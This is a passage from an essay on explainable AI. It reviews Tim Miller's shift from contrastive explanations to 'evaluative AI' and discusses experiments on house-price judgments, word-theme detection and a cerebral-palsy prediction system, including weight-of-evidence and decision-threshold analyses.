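By 2023 Miller no longer thought better explanations of a machine's recommendations were the solution. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that recommending an answer and then explaining it may make decisions worse. People ignore good recommendations or follow bad ones, and often pay too little attention to the explanations for them to help. He mentions a study in which expert board-game players used an AI assistant. Many hardly engaged with its recommendations, and adding explanations did not produce a statistically significant improvement in their decisions. In the 2021 talk he had been more optimistic, saying his group had applied the findings from social science to problems from credit scoring to illegal fishing "with good results".

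Miller asks readers to imagine two friends: Bluster, who tells you the right decision and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster. The audience's preference is weak support for a new design, especially since Miller reports experiments in which users liked the most effective methods least. He also expects that people may not like his proposal because of the effort it demands.

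Miller calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI". In his example, a program examines a skin lesion and narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without choosing among them. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma can see that the lesion's colour and scarring support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it. She can then check the other two in the same way. Miller favours this approach for important decisions that people have time to consider, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made on a large scale.

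The proposal still relies on social science, but on a different part of it. In 2017 Miller and colleagues recommended research on how people explain events to each other. In 2023 Miller built mainly on research by Klein and others into how experts make decisions, which holds that experts form a likely hypothesis and then look for evidence for and against it. He thinks his earlier findings still apply, including the one about contrast, but he now objects that a contrastive explanation of a recommendation is a form of persuasion, because it gives reasons for the machine's answer and against the alternatives. An XAI researcher who had followed the 2017 advice closely might well have built the kind of system Miller later criticised.

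### Tests of the new proposal

Le and colleagues, who include Miller and Sonenberg, ran what they believed was the first controlled test. They asked 302 people online to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. A model supplied the "weight of evidence" that each feature of a house gave to each price band:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Here h is a hypothesis, such as a high price, and x is a feature, such as the age of the house. If 60% of high-priced houses are new and only 20% of the others are, being new counts log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative number counts against the hypothesis.

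| What participants saw | Brier score (lower is better) | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, with the evidence for and against it | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence about all three price bands, with the answer hidden | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score penalises people for being confident and wrong. Participants who could examine all three price bands had the best scores and took no longer than the others.

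The design favoured the new approach because the researchers had chosen houses so that the model was wrong half the time. Anything that makes people agree less with such a model will tend to help. If the model had been wrong 10% of the time and people had behaved the same way, those who saw its answer would have wrongly followed or wrongly rejected it in about 23% of cases, compared with 27% for those who saw evidence about every band. On these figures, the new approach does better only if the model is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. The successful group also saw evidence about three price bands while the others saw evidence about one, so the extra information may have helped more than the missing recommendation.

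Evidence can also mislead people when no recommendation comes with it. For one house, every feature favoured a medium price and all the participants chose that price, but the correct answer was high.

A later experiment did not find the same benefit. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others explored the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation.

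Benk and Miller argue that accuracy scores do not show changes in how much evidence people require. They measure this threshold as c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], where H is the share of real themes a person finds, F is the share of absent themes they wrongly report, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher c means the person needs more evidence before reporting a theme. Recommendations alone lowered the threshold by 0.19 from an estimated baseline of 1.16, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. The largest shift came with traditional explanations, as one would expect if Miller's criticism is right.

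Whether the shift does harm depends on the task. At a threshold of 1.16, someone who distinguishes real themes from absent ones moderately well (a score of 1 on the standard measure) would find about 25 of every 100 real themes and wrongly report 5 of every 100 absent ones. At 0.82, the figures would be 37 and 9. Benk and Miller have forensic investigations in mind, where four more false accusations could be disastrous. In screening for a treatable disease, twelve more detected cases might easily be worth four more false alarms. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but their participants were lay people who differed in their knowledge of the task, so the study is weak evidence about doctors or detectives.

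The evidence from practice is encouraging but slight. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) follows a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a system that predicts infants' risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos. XAI methods had failed to give clinicians satisfactory explanations. A simple graph of the predictions worked better, because clinicians could check it against their own assessments. Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as support for Miller's approach, but they credit the discovery to repeated prototypes and observation of the clinicians. The trial involved three clinicians and nine infants, and the clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment. It therefore shows what made them trust the system, but not whether the system would have improved their decisions.

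### What premise 6 can claim

Premise 6 is too strong if it means that explanations modelled on human ones would have served users better. Nobody has shown this, and some habits of human explanation, such as preferring a simple cause to a more likely one, would be faults in a machine. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that psychology gives XAI researchers ideas worth testing, warnings about how people misread explanations, and sound ways to run the tests.

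Researchers can't learn from social science in advance which idea will work. Miller knew the literature on explanation about as well as anyone in AI, and within six years he had moved to a different theory and a different kind of system. Researchers who had read everything he recommended in 2017 would still have needed to test their explanations on the intended users. The team in Norway relied mainly on watching its clinicians to find something they could use.
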